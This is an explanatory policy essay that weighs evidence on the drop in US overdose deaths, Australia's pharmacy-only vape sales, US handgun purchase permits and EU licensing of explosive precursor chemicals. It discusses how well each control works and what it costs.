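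Campaigners for health-based drug policy, such as the Drug Policy Alliance (2026), credit naloxone and treatment with methadone and buprenorphine for much of the fall in overdose deaths. These remedies save individual lives, but the timing of the fall doesn't closely match recent changes in the rules. Naloxone reached shops after the decline had begun, buprenorphine use barely changed, and looser methadone rules took effect only in October 2024, as HealthDay's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Fell to Pre-Pandemic Levels in 2025* (2026) notes. Canada made naloxone available without a prescription in 2016, seven years before deaths there fell. The HEALing Communities Study, a large American trial, funded extra naloxone, treatment and safer prescribing in randomly chosen communities. Opioid deaths there were 9 per cent lower than in the comparison communities, a difference that could have been due to chance.

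The ambulance records are consistent with a larger role for naloxone than Midgette and Reuter allow. Overdose calls fell by 25 to 30 per cent between 2022 and 2025, which they read as a sign that people were having fewer overdoses. Deaths involving fentanyl fell by about half between mid-2023 and August 2025. Deaths per call must therefore have fallen by roughly 30 per cent, so each recorded overdose was less likely to kill. Weaker fentanyl could explain that, but so could more naloxone or fewer people using drugs alone.

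Dasgupta emphasises changes in behaviour, and a change in the drug supply may have caused some of them. Traffickers began mixing fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe wounds. The share of fentanyl powder containing it rose from about 20 per cent in early 2022 to almost 40 per cent two years later. Of 52 people interviewed in two Midwestern cities, all with recent experience of an overdose reversal, 46 reported using less, changing how they took the drug, or abstaining. Xylazine and the decline in deaths both spread from east to west. This evidence suggests that xylazine may have helped reduce deaths, but the interviews cannot establish how many it prevented, and the sedative also does serious harm.

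The remaining explanation is that fewer people are at risk. Fortune (2026) mentions research suggesting that fewer teenagers take up drugs and that many users have died. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, and a national survey estimated that only 816,000 people had used it in 2023. With 70,000 deaths a year, a group of that size would shrink by 9 per cent annually, or about 16 per cent in two years, if nobody joined. A 16 per cent drop is a third of the observed fall in fentanyl deaths. The true contribution could be larger, because the people most at risk die first or because others stopped using. It could be much smaller, since Midgette and Reuter believe the survey misses most users. New York City gives another reason for doubt, because fentanyl arrived there early, yet overdose deaths doubled from 1,497 in 2019 to 3,026 in 2022.

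A disruption of supply is the best single explanation for such a large fall across so many states at once, but safer behaviour and a shrinking group of users probably contributed too. The disruption has also lasted longer than the effects of the American action against two chemical suppliers in 1995, which had mostly disappeared within eighteen months. Driscoll's *Study* (2026), the University of Maryland's account of the *Science* research, notes that producers can still use other ingredients and methods. They can also switch to other drugs. According to CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year amid a changing drug supply*, a toxicology laboratory identified 27 new drugs in 2025 and another 23 in the first five months of 2026. One substance it is tracking is a synthetic opioid described as up to ten times as strong as fentanyl.

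Better data would have narrowed the dispute. Until 2017 the Drug Enforcement Administration gave researchers detailed records of the price and purity of the drugs it seized or bought undercover. A separate programme that interviewed people under arrest, who make a large share of drug purchases, ended in 2013. Midgette and Reuter want the government to restore both and to test wastewater nationally. Many European countries test it in individual cities. Unlike death counts, wastewater tests could show almost at once whether people were consuming less fentanyl.

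## Prescription-only vapes in Australia

Vapes can help smokers by replacing a more dangerous product, as buprenorphine does for people addicted to opioids. A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid into a mist that the user inhales. The liquid usually contains nicotine, which is addictive, but most of the harm from smoking comes from burning tobacco. Switching completely to vaping therefore reduces a smoker's risk, but a teenager who has never smoked takes on a new one. Australian supermarkets sell cigarettes to any adult, but since July 2024 only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes.

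### One rule for two groups

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW 2024), a government agency, reports that vapes may help smokers quit, but that people who have never smoked are about three times as likely to start smoking if they vape. Vaping may not be the cause, since teenagers willing to try one may be willing to try the other anyway.

Many vapers smoke or used to smoke, but many others never have. In SAHMRI's *Smoking and vaping in South Australia*, a survey of 2,993 people in 2025, 24 per cent of smokers vaped, compared with 7 per cent of ex-smokers and 2.9 per cent of people who had never smoked. People who had never smoked still made up about 30 per cent of vapers, because they are the majority of the population.

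Suppose, using invented figures, that a lifetime of smoking does 100 units of harm and a lifetime of vaping does 10. A smoker who switches avoids 90 units and a non-smoker who takes up vaping suffers 10, so to break even, a rule has to deter nine new vapers for each smoker it stops from switching. If vaping would lead one in ten new vapers to switch to smoking, the average harm per new vaper rises to 19 units and the break-even number falls to about five. If vaping does 30 units of harm and never leads to smoking, the number is between two and three. Nobody has followed vapers for long enough to measure the real figures, so people who agree about the Australian data can still disagree about the rule.

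The prescription requirement was meant to let doctors approve vapes for smokers who had failed to quit by other means and refuse everyone else. *Policy Debates Regarding Nicotine Vaping Products in Australia* quotes a representative of the Thoracic Society of Australia and New Zealand, who called this a "sensible harm-reduction approach" at a public hearing in 2017.

### From prescription to pharmacy counter

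Australia had classed nicotine for vaping as a prescription medicine since 2011. From October 2021, buyers needed a prescription to get nicotine vapes from a pharmacy or import them, according to *New image, same tactics*, a paper on the industry's marketing and lobbying. Shops could still sell nicotine-free vapes to adults, so suppliers labelled nicotine vapes as nicotine-free or left the contents off the label. Inspectors could identify nicotine vapes only by paying for a laboratory test.

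Doctors were also reluctant to prescribe vapes, as the title of one study of general practitioners, *‘Why do we have to be the gatekeepers?’*, suggests. Their professional college advised them to consider vapes only after standard treatments had failed. In the 2022–23 national household survey, only 13 per cent of vapers had a prescription, according to Drug Trends, an Australian drug-monitoring programme.

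The government tightened the rules in 2024. It banned imports of disposable vapes in January and ended imports of all other non-prescription vapes soon afterwards. On 1 July it restricted the sale of all vapes, with or without nicotine, to pharmacies. Inspectors no longer had to prove what a vape contained, because any vape on sale in an ordinary shop was illegal.

The prescription requirement for most adults lasted three more months. Since 1 October 2024, adults have been able to buy vapes with up to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre without a prescription, where state law allows. The Australian Department of Health's *Vaping fact sheet for prescribers* (2024) lists the conditions: buyers must talk to the pharmacist about the dose and other ways to quit, prove their age, and buy no more than a month's supply. Under-18s and anyone who wants a stronger product still need a prescription.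 The only legal flavours are mint, menthol and tobacco.

Pharmacists had little time to prepare. Tobacco researchers writing in InSight+ (2024) had also proposed that pharmacists supply vapes, but with time for consultation and for a clinical group to develop training and guidelines. The Pharmacy Guild of Australia, which represents pharmacy owners, objected to selling vapes that the medicines regulator had not approved. Manufacturers only have to notify the regulator that a vape meets its standards.

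### Who uses the legal channel

When pharmacists sell a vape without a prescription, they report the sale to the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The TGA's *Special Access Scheme (SAS): Supply of Therapeutic Vapes* (2025) records 4,431 such sales in October 2024 and 7,302 in August 2025, with little growth after May. About 730 of the country's roughly 6,000 pharmacies made the August sales.

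Survey results for 2025 suggest that Australia has around 840,000 daily vapers. If each August sale supplied a different person for a month, pharmacists were supplying fewer than 1 in 100 daily vapers without a prescription. The count excludes prescription sales, but other sources also indicate that the legal market is tiny. UMSU's *Most Young Australians who Smoke are Buying Illegally, Studies Find*, from a Melbourne student newspaper, cites the 2025 household survey as finding that 2.5 per cent of vapers had obtained vapes from a physical pharmacy and 4.8 per cent from an online one. The Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner, a federal official, has estimated that 95.7 per cent of vapes sold in Australia are illegal (Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026)).

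### Smoking and vaping before and after

The best evidence on vaping is the National Drug Strategy Household Survey, which AIHW runs about every three years among people aged 14 and over. More than 21,000 people took part in 2022–23, and more than 17,500 between June and December 2025. The data are self-reported, and AIHW draws a new sample each time, so the survey cannot track whether individuals switch between vaping and smoking.

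Most of the 2025 figures below are from AIHW's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years*, and most of the earlier ones are from AIHW's *National Drug Strategy Household Survey* and ANMJ's *Smoking rates fall as vaping triples new data reveals*. Chapman (2026), a retired public-health professor who supports the restrictions, gives the figures for 14- to 17-year-olds. "Current" vaping includes people who vape less than once a month.

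| Share of each group | 2019 | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily smoking, 14 and over | 11.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Current vaping, 14 and over | 2.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Daily vaping, 14 and over | – | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Current vaping, 14–17 | – | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Current vaping, 18–24 | 5.3% | 20.6% | 14.0% |
| Daily vaping, 18–24 | – | 9.3% | 8.3% |

Australia's 2021 prescription rule did not stop young people from taking up vaping. Current vaping among 18- to 24-year-olds nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2022–23, and fell only after the government restricted imports and ordinary shop sales. The timing is consistent with the 2024 restrictions having worked, but we cannot tell from two surveys three years apart when the fall began.

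About five-sixths of the fall among 18- to 24-year-olds was in occasional vaping, which dropped from 11.3 to 5.8 per cent. Daily vaping, the pattern most likely to involve addiction, hardly changed. The restrictions may therefore have discouraged experimenters but done little for people who already vaped daily. In InDaily Queensland's *Daily smokers butt out, as vaping rates stall* (2026), AIHW's acting chief executive, Louise Gates, said experts had feared that casual vapers would become daily ones. She said this did not seem to be happening, but could change.

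The effect of the rules on smoking is unclear. Between 2019 and 2022–23, daily smoking fell by 2.7 percentage points while vaping nearly tripled. By 2025, daily smoking had fallen by another 2.7 points and vaping had declined slightly. The later fall is evidence against the prediction that restricting vapes would drive young people back to cigarettes. But smoking had been declining since at least 2001, when the daily rate was 19.5 per cent.

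Generation Vape (2025), an online survey of 14- to 17-year-olds repeated every six months, also reports early signs that fewer teenagers are vaping and that vapes are harder to get. Many who vaped still bought from tobacconists and vape shops. Teenagers who answer online surveys may differ from those who don't.

### The illegal market

Illegal sellers supply both vapes and cigarettes, often from the same shop, but the two markets have different causes. A typical legal pack of 20 cigarettes costs A$43, including about A$31 in tax. Smuggled packs sell for around A$15 (Tobacco Reporter's *Extent of Australia’s Illicit Tobacco Crisis Coming to Light*). The tobacco tax more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, which increased smugglers' price advantage. Vapes are not subject to this tax, so the illegal vape market is more a result of the limits on legal sales.

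Official estimates of the market's size vary because they measure different things. The figure for all nicotine comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), an experimental estimate based on traces of nicotine in wastewater.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 2023–24 | Tobacco | 25% |
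| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner | 2024–25 | Tobacco | 50–60% |
| Statistics bureau | 2025 | All nicotine, including vapes | 80% |

The Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco's *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, an opposition document, notes that the bureau's estimate falls to 69 per cent when it covers roughly the same products and period as the commissioner's. The tax office is reviewing its method because newer data suggest its figure is too low. The wastewater method covers about 60 per cent of the population and cannot show whether nicotine came from cigarettes or vapes, so the bureau must make assumptions about the split.

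The bureau also found that total nicotine consumption rose by almost 40 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while the population grew by 14 per cent. Consumption per person therefore rose by about a fifth. But in the household survey, the share of people who had used any nicotine product in the past year fell from 17.4 per cent in 2022–23 to 15.2 per cent in 2025. Chapman suggests that fewer people are each consuming more nicotine, which would explain both findings, and points to newer vapes that deliver far more of it.

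Criminal groups have fought over the trade. Victoria Police have linked more than 100 arson attacks since March 2023 to illegal tobacco, and inspectors in the state work in pairs for safety. Cigarettes bring in much of the money, so it is unclear how much of the violence would stop if shops could sell vapes legally.

Enforcement began late and varies between states. In November 2025, New South Wales gave officials power to close offending shops, and they had closed 66 by early February 2026. Victoria had 14 licensing inspectors for an estimated 8,000 tobacco retailers, and its licensing scheme does not cover vapes. CAPHRA (2026), a coalition of pro-vaping consumer groups, told a Senate inquiry that closed shops reopen within weeks under a new name or at another address.

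### New Zealand and the United Kingdom

New Zealand and the United Kingdom let adults buy vapes as consumer goods. New Zealand set up its regulated retail market in 2020. Daily smoking in the country's health survey fell from 16.4 per cent of adults in 2011/12 to 6.9 per cent in 2023/24. In the UK, legal tobacco sales have halved since 2019, though *Why are UK tobacco sales falling?* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, traces a steady decline in cigarette sales back to 2015.

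Chapman compares the latest national surveys:

| Country | Current smoking | Current vaping | Ages | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.8% | 6.0% | 14 and over | 2025 |
| New Zealand | 8.3% | 13.8% | 15 and over | 2024/25 |
| Great Britain | 9.1% | 10.0% | 16 and over | 2024 |

The difference in smoking between Australia and New Zealand is too small to mean much, because the surveys differ in method and age range. Two surveys of England alone gave smoking rates of 10.4 and 14.6 per cent, a wider gap than between any two countries in the table. The difference in vaping is much larger and appears among teenagers too. New Zealand's ASH, a separate charity, found that 7.1 per cent of pupils aged 14 and 15 vaped every day in 2025. In Australia, only 6.4 per cent of 14- to 17-year-olds vaped at all.

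Youth vaping is also falling in New Zealand. The share of these pupils who had ever tried a vape fell from 34.7 to 31.0 per cent between 2024 and 2025, the fourth yearly fall in a row. Some of Australia's decline might therefore have happened even without pharmacy-only sale.

Both countries have since tightened their rules, and each banned disposable vapes in June 2025. Vape Club's *The 2026 Illegal Vapes and Nicotine Product Report* (2026), published by a British online retailer, found disposables still on sale after the ban. One industry estimate is that up to one in three vapes sold in the UK is illegal. Vape companies have an interest in emphasising illegal competition, but even this estimate is far below Australia's 95.7 per cent. Official estimates put the share of UK tobacco duty lost to the illegal trade at 13.8 per cent, down from 21.7 per cent in 2006/7.

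These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the vape rules, because Australia raised tobacco taxes steeply over the same years and smoking was already falling in all three countries. Australia's rules also never kept vapes from most smokers, since illegal ones were easy to find, so we can't learn from Australia what happens to smoking when smokers can't get vapes.

### The case for the pharmacy rule

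Supporters can point out that youth vaping has begun to fall without the rise in smoking that opponents predicted. *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026), by the Australian stop-smoking service Quit, reports that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had never smoked rose from 83.4 to 90.0 per cent between the last two household surveys. Three-quarters of respondents supported pharmacy-only sale. Even a poorly enforced rule can discourage beginners if it removes advertising, sweet flavours and displays from ordinary shops, and Generation Vape found that teenagers saw much less vape advertising on social media.

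Some critics doubt the survey because people who buy illegal products might not admit it. Chapman answers that Australia doesn't prosecute people for possessing small amounts, and that the same survey has asked about illegal drugs since 2001. Under-reporting could create a false decline only if it grew between surveys, and nobody has shown that it did.

A more difficult objection is that young people may have switched from vapes to other nicotine products. In 2025, 8.4 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds had used nicotine pouches, which go between the lip and gum, in the past year. Shops could not lawfully sell these either. The survey had not measured pouch use separately before, so its results cannot show how much of this use replaced vaping. On 24 July 2026 the government closed the last legal ways to obtain pouches.

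The fall in occasional vaping is large enough that the 2024 restrictions probably contributed to it, although New Zealand's experience suggests that they did not cause all of it.

### The case against it

Opponents argue that the legal channel is so narrow that it protects almost nobody. Pharmacists check buyers' ages and limit the strength of vapes, but illegal sellers have no reason to do either. Farsalinos (2026), in *How Australia has Lost Control of the Nicotine Market?*, argues that heavy taxes and medical-only access together let criminals take over the market. The restrictions also disadvantage smokers who obey the law, because they have to find one of the few participating pharmacies, while illegal shops sell both cheap cigarettes and vapes of unknown strength.

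Supporters reply that the illegal cigarette trade has grown rapidly even though thousands of shops sell cigarettes legally, so letting more shops sell vapes would not necessarily prevent smuggling. They also warn that ordinary retailers would again have a reason to market vapes to young people. The comparison with cigarettes is of limited use, because smuggled cigarettes compete mainly by avoiding a tax that vapes do not carry. Lightly taxed legal vapes could probably win back many adult customers, as the lower illegal share in the UK suggests.

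According to the 2025 household survey, daily smoking in Australia fell by about a third in roughly three years. This weakens another argument against the rule. *Why We Need Greater, Not Less, Access to Reduced-Risk Nicotine Products* links the rule to a "stalling" of the country's decline in smoking, with falls of only 0.3 per cent a year.

In September 2026 a Senate committee led by the opposition Liberals concluded that pharmacy-only sale had pushed consumers towards the black market. Clearing the Air reports that the committee's majority recommended rules like New Zealand's and an immediate freeze on tobacco tax. Labor and Greens senators opposed wider vape sales. The majority did not specify which shops could sell vapes or how they would check customers' ages, though those details would largely determine how many teenagers, as well as smokers, could get vapes.

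## Licences for guns and for explosive ingredients

Under a licensing system, a public authority decides who may buy a product, instead of the shop. An Australian pharmacist has a few minutes to decide whether to sell somebody a vape, whereas an American police department that issues gun permits can spend weeks searching records first. The European Union (EU) lets its member countries license private buyers of some chemicals that bomb-makers have used.

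The effects of a gun licence are much easier to measure than those of a licence for explosive ingredients. Guns killed 48,830 Americans in 2021, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, so when a state changes its permit law, researchers can look for a rise or fall of dozens of deaths a year. Attacks with home-made explosives are so rare in Europe that a rule could prevent half of them without a clear change in the figures.

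### How a gun permit works

Under US federal law, anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer fills in an application in the shop. The dealer sends it to the FBI, which usually completes a background check within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Federal law does not require a check for sales between private individuals, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

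A permit-to-purchase law adds several steps before the sale. EFSGV's *Firearm Licensing*, from an advocacy group that supports these laws, describes the usual process, which Connecticut adopted for handguns in 1995:

1. The buyer completes a safety course, of at least eight hours in Connecticut.
2. He applies to the police and usually gives his fingerprints.
3. The police check his background, and may take weeks to do so.
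4. If they approve him, he shows the permit to the seller, who may be a dealer or a private owner.

Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21, so studies of its law measure the effect of both changes together.

The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, argues in *Permit to Purchase* (2021) that the permit is irrelevant because every purchase from a retailer already goes through an FBI check. But some states also require the permit for private sales. Fingerprinting makes it harder to use someone else's name, and a person who buys guns for a criminal has to appear before the police first.

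### Connecticut's law and Missouri's repeal

Missouri did the opposite of Connecticut and abolished its decades-old permit requirement for handguns in August 2007. If permits prevent deaths, gun deaths should have fallen in Connecticut and risen in Missouri, compared with what would have happened if the laws had not changed.

No single state is a close enough match for either, so researchers construct a "synthetic" one from several. Let Y(j,t) be the gun homicide rate in state j in year t. The researchers give each comparison state a weight w(j), with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average follows Connecticut's rate as closely as possible before the law. The estimated effect in a later year is then:

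effect in year t = Connecticut's rate − Σ w(j) × Y(j,t)

The researchers repeat the calculation for states that did not change their laws. If many of those states have gaps as large as Connecticut's, Connecticut's may be due to chance.

Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) applied this method to data from 1984 to 2005, with 39 states available for comparison. They estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent. According to *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, a simpler comparison of the changes in Connecticut and in other states also showed a fall, but a smaller one. Later studies used more years of data:

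| Change in the law | Outcome | Data up to | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1995 | Gun homicides | 2005 | −40% |
| Connecticut, 1995 | Gun homicides | 2017 | −28% |
| Connecticut, 1995 | Gun suicides | 2012 | −15% |
| Connecticut, 1995 | Gun suicides | 2017 | −33% |
| Missouri repeal, 2007 | Gun homicides | 2010 | +23% |
| Missouri repeal, 2007 | Gun homicides | 2017 | +47% |
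| Missouri repeal, 2007 | Gun suicides | 2012 | +16% |
| Missouri repeal, 2007 | Gun suicides | 2017 | +24% |

*Firearm Purchaser Licensing*, a policy report by Villarreal, Barnhorst and colleagues, gives the Connecticut figures up to 2017 and puts the rise in Missouri's gun homicides at 25 per cent. The Missouri figures up to 2017 are from Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020), the suicide figures up to 2012 from Cassandra Crifasi and colleagues (2015), and the earliest Missouri figure from Daniel Webster and colleagues (2014).

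All eight estimates are in the same direction, but their size depends heavily on the period studied. In Connecticut, adding twelve years of data shrank the estimated effect on homicides by almost a third. The 2015 study compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states that was mostly Rhode Island, a small state where a few unusual years can change the result. The studies are also not independent, because an overlapping group of researchers, many at Johns Hopkins University, carried out most of them.

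The larger Missouri estimate includes the years after 2014, when homicides rose in St Louis following the unrest over a police shooting in nearby Ferguson. McCourt and colleagues found that non-gun homicides also rose by 18 per cent relative to the comparison states, which a permit law cannot explain. Missouri had also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007. The 23 per cent estimate is more credible because it covers only the first three years and Webster and colleagues found no matching rise in non-gun homicides.

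Police traces of guns used in crime support the estimate. Before the repeal, about 56 per cent of the guns that Missouri police recovered and traced had first been sold in the state. By 2011 the share was over 70 per cent, as one would expect if criminals could get guns locally more easily.

The evidence on suicide has a different weakness. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* linked the repeal to a rise of about a fifth in gun suicides among people aged 19 to 24. The researchers also compared suicides by other methods to check for substitution, but Missouri's rate of these among young adults was already higher than the synthetic state's in 2006, the year before the repeal, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether people changed methods.

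### RAND's verdict on permits

Since 2016, RAND has reviewed American research on gun laws and graded the evidence for each effect, from weakest to strongest, as "inconclusive", "limited", "moderate" or "supportive". RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defines evidence as "inconclusive" when equally rigorous studies disagree, or when a single study finds only an uncertain effect. Evidence is "limited" when at least one sound study finds a significant effect and no study of equal or better quality contradicts it.

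RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported limited evidence that permit laws reduce suicides among adults. The evidence on homicides was inconclusive, and NSSF quoted that finding against permit laws the following year. In its 2024 edition, RAND also found limited evidence that permit laws may reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). The fifth and last scheduled edition, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies. RAND (2026) announced "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce total and gun homicides. It now rates the evidence for both effects as limited, according to Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026).

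The estimates agree well, but the several studies of Connecticut and Missouri cover only two changes in the law, which helps justify a grade just one step above inconclusive. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that researchers have only 50 states to compare, and that even gun homicides are statistically rare. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* nevertheless rates the evidence as strong. RAND's caution is easier to defend for the size of the effect than for its direction.

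*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* examined permits and background checks separately across all the states. States that required a permit for every type of gun had gun homicide rates 18.3 per cent lower than otherwise expected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 32.0 per cent lower). States that extended background checks to all sales but required no permit had rates 3.7 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Permit laws were not associated with homicides by other means.

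This suggests that the permit process prevents deaths that a background check at the point of sale does not. The result is uncertain because few states license buyers of every type of gun, and those states may differ from the others in ways the model does not account for. RAND also disagrees about background checks. Napoletano reports moderate evidence that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides.

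Guns also cross state borders, so people in a state with strict laws may get them from a state with lenient ones. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* found that a permit requirement was associated with fewer gun deaths in nearby states as well as in the state that had it. If that association is causal, studies that use neighbouring states as a comparison group will underestimate the effect of a permit law.

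### The cost to gun buyers

None of these estimates includes the loss to lawful buyers, but a rough calculation suggests that it is smaller than the benefit. The 23 per cent rise in Missouri was about 1.1 extra deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly 65 a year. American agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million. If 200,000 people a year needed a permit and each lost $200 in fees and time, the total loss would be $40 million a year, which preventing four deaths would outweigh. The permit would therefore pass the misuse-use test even if its true effect were a tenth of the estimate.

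The calculation leaves out people who give up on buying a gun because of the licensing process. Some of them want one for protection, and nobody has measured well what they lose. County Health Rankings considers it unclear how licensing laws affect racial and social disparities, and considers licences to own a gun more open to discriminatory enforcement than licences to buy one.

A US gun permit law can be unconstitutional even if its public benefits outweigh its burdens. In *Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected weighing the two and told judges to test gun laws against the country's historical tradition of regulation. The Court did not condemn permits as such, but it left room to challenge carry-permit schemes with very long waits or excessive fees.

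### The EU's rules on explosive ingredients

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied since February 2021 to chemicals that have ordinary uses in homes, farms and factories but can also be used to make explosives. It restricts some of them above a set concentration. Private buyers are refused these by default, so the controls are stricter on them than a gun permit is. Other chemicals stay on open sale, but businesses must report suspicious purchases of them.

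For restricted products, the rules depend on who is buying:

| Buyer | May he buy? | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public without a licence | No | Refuse |
| Member of the public with a licence | Some products, up to a higher strength limit | Check the licence and identity, and record the purchase on the licence |
| Professional user, such as a farmer or a manufacturer | Yes | Check identity, business and intended use |
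| Another dealer | Yes | Make the same checks as for a professional user |

Each country decides whether to issue licences. If it does, the authority must consider whether the applicant needs the product, whether a weaker product or an alternative would do, and how they would store it. EUbusiness notes that the authority must also carry out security screening, including a check for criminal convictions. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

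Sellers keep their records of professional buyers for 18 months. They need not repeat the check for a regular customer within a year unless the order differs markedly from earlier ones. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, whether or not they complete the sale. Grounds for suspicion may include a customer who cannot explain the product's intended use, refuses to prove their identity or insists on an unusual method of payment. The same deadline applies to reporting significant thefts and losses. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions and help their sellers make the required checks.

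The burden therefore falls mostly on hobbyists and householders, who lose the stronger products or have to apply for a licence, and on shops, which have to train staff to recognise these products among hundreds of others. Professional users keep their access if they complete some paperwork, so the control is better targeted than a complete ban. This exemption also makes it easier to abuse than a ban, because a seller may struggle to tell whether a small business is genuine.

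### One market, several regimes

Until 2021, looser EU rules dating from 2013 let each country ban sales of restricted products to the public, issue licences or, for some products, only require the seller to register the sale. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2018) says those rules aimed to reduce the risk of misuse and to let the chemicals move freely between countries for their many legitimate uses.

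The two aims conflict when countries choose different controls. If one country bans a product and its neighbour only registers buyers, people can cross the border or order online to get it, much as people from Oregon bought cold medicine in nearby states. The ban then loses much of its benefit, while law-abiding residents still go without the product. A company that sells across Europe also has to follow a different procedure in each country.

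The 2019 Regulation ended the option of registration, so a country must now either deny the public access or require a licence. Governments may not cite the risk of explosives to restrict listed products below the set strength, which keeps trade in the weaker versions open. A government that discovers a new danger can impose a temporary restriction, but it must notify the Commission, which may tell it to withdraw the measure. A hobbyist may still get a licence in one country and be refused everywhere else.

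Rules on fireworks still differ between EU countries. The Brussels Times' *Fireworks in EU* explains that EU law is meant to let fireworks move freely, but countries may restrict sales to the public for reasons such as safety and public order. Jacobs reports in *EU to introduce stricter rules for fireworks after appeal by the Netherlands* that the Netherlands has banned the heaviest types since 2020, while Italian companies make them legally. Criminals often use these heavy fireworks in explosive attacks. Dutch police counted 1,525 attacks with explosives of all kinds in 2025.

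The European Commission plans to propose stricter rules for heavy fireworks, which could apply from 2030. The proposal is expected to include a "European fireworks passport" to prove that a professional may possess them. Italy may resist in order to protect its fireworks industry, a problem Sri Lanka did not face when it banned imported pesticides. The rules also matter for the controls on chemicals, because someone who cannot buy explosive ingredients might use fireworks instead.

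### How to judge a control on rare attacks

Between 2015 and 2019 terrorists used home-made explosives in attacks on Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Lyon and the Parsons Green area of London, according to the European Commission. All five attacks happened after the 2013 rules took effect in September 2014. The rules therefore did not stop every attacker, but nobody knows how many others gave up or chose another weapon.

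Bomb attacks are too rare for the methods that researchers used in Connecticut. Suppose a state has 100 gun homicides a year and a permit law cuts them to 72. If the underlying rate were steady, chance would produce a count that low less than once in 200 years. Now suppose Europe would have ten bomb attacks in five years without a control, and the control halves the risk. Evaluators who want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false positive could conclude that the control worked only if there were four attacks or fewer. Even if they knew the old rate exactly, they would have only a 44 per cent chance of seeing so few.

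A rule can be worthwhile even if its effect is too small to detect. Suppose the EU's controls cost buyers, shops and authorities €40 million a year, and a serious attack does €400 million of harm. The controls would break even if they prevented one attack every ten years. The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation was due in February 2026, five years after the controls began to apply. A count of attacks over five years could not reveal an effect of that size.

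Evaluators can instead measure the steps by which the rule is meant to prevent attacks. Since 2022 each country has had to report every year how many licences people applied for and received, how many suspicious transactions, thefts and losses businesses reported, and how many inspections it carried out. These figures are useful but ambiguous. Reports may rise because more people are planning attacks or because shop staff are better trained. A country may issue few licences because it has discouraged dangerous applicants or because a tedious form has put off legitimate users such as gardeners.

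Test purchases would be more informative. An inspector without a licence tries to buy a restricted product, online or in a shop, and records whether the seller refuses and whether they report the attempt. Police files on foiled and completed plots could show where suspects got their materials. A shift from shops to theft or to unlisted substances would be evidence that the control had blocked one source but led plotters to use another. A survey of lawful users could measure what they had lost. None of these results would show how many attacks the rules had prevented, but if most shops sold to the inspector, the rules probably hadn't prevented many.

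### Tip-offs, records and delay

Refusing a sale does little on its own to stop a buyer who can try another shop. Suppose 40 per cent of shops sell without checking, 30 per cent refuse without reporting the buyer, and 30 per cent refuse and report him. A buyer who keeps trying will eventually find a shop that sells to him, but there is a 43 per cent chance that another shop reports him first. If every shop that refused also reported him, that chance would be 60 per cent, even though no more shops refused.

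A tip-off can help stop an attack even when the buyer doesn't need a licence. In 2011 an American supply company reported a suspicious order from a student in Texas, the FBI investigated, and a court later convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. The same year, a man carried out an attack in Norway months after customs had passed a warning about his purchase from abroad to the security service. An official inquiry found that the service had not followed it up. Reporting duties therefore work only if investigators have enough time to read the reports, nearly all of which will concern harmless people.

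A licence makes a dangerous buyer more likely to be caught because it creates a record to compare with the purchase. The authority can see that an applicant has a violent conviction or that what he bought doesn't match his stated purpose. Records also help investigators after a crime, as the Missouri gun traces helped researchers. But licensing also gives the state a list of lawful buyers, most of whom will never be of interest to the police, and the list can leak or be used for other purposes.

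For some gun deaths, the most useful part of a permit is the delay it causes. Suicides made up 53.9 per cent of American gun deaths in 2021, and many people in a crisis would pass a criminal record check. According to Napoletano, RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and rates the evidence that permits reduce homicides lower. A permit that takes weeks to obtain acts as a waiting period, but mainly for a first purchase. Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, lists permits that last 90 days for handguns in New Jersey and five years in New York. A buyer with four years left on his permit faces no further wait unless the state has a separate rule requiring one.

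A few weeks' delay is less likely to change the mind of someone planning a bomb attack. It is useful against him only if the police are already investigating him or his application prompts them to start.

### The American approach to explosive ingredients

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules for shops. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018), a National Academies report, compared banning sales to the public, licensing buyers, requiring sellers to keep records and report suspicions, and voluntary measures that would leave the law largely unchanged.

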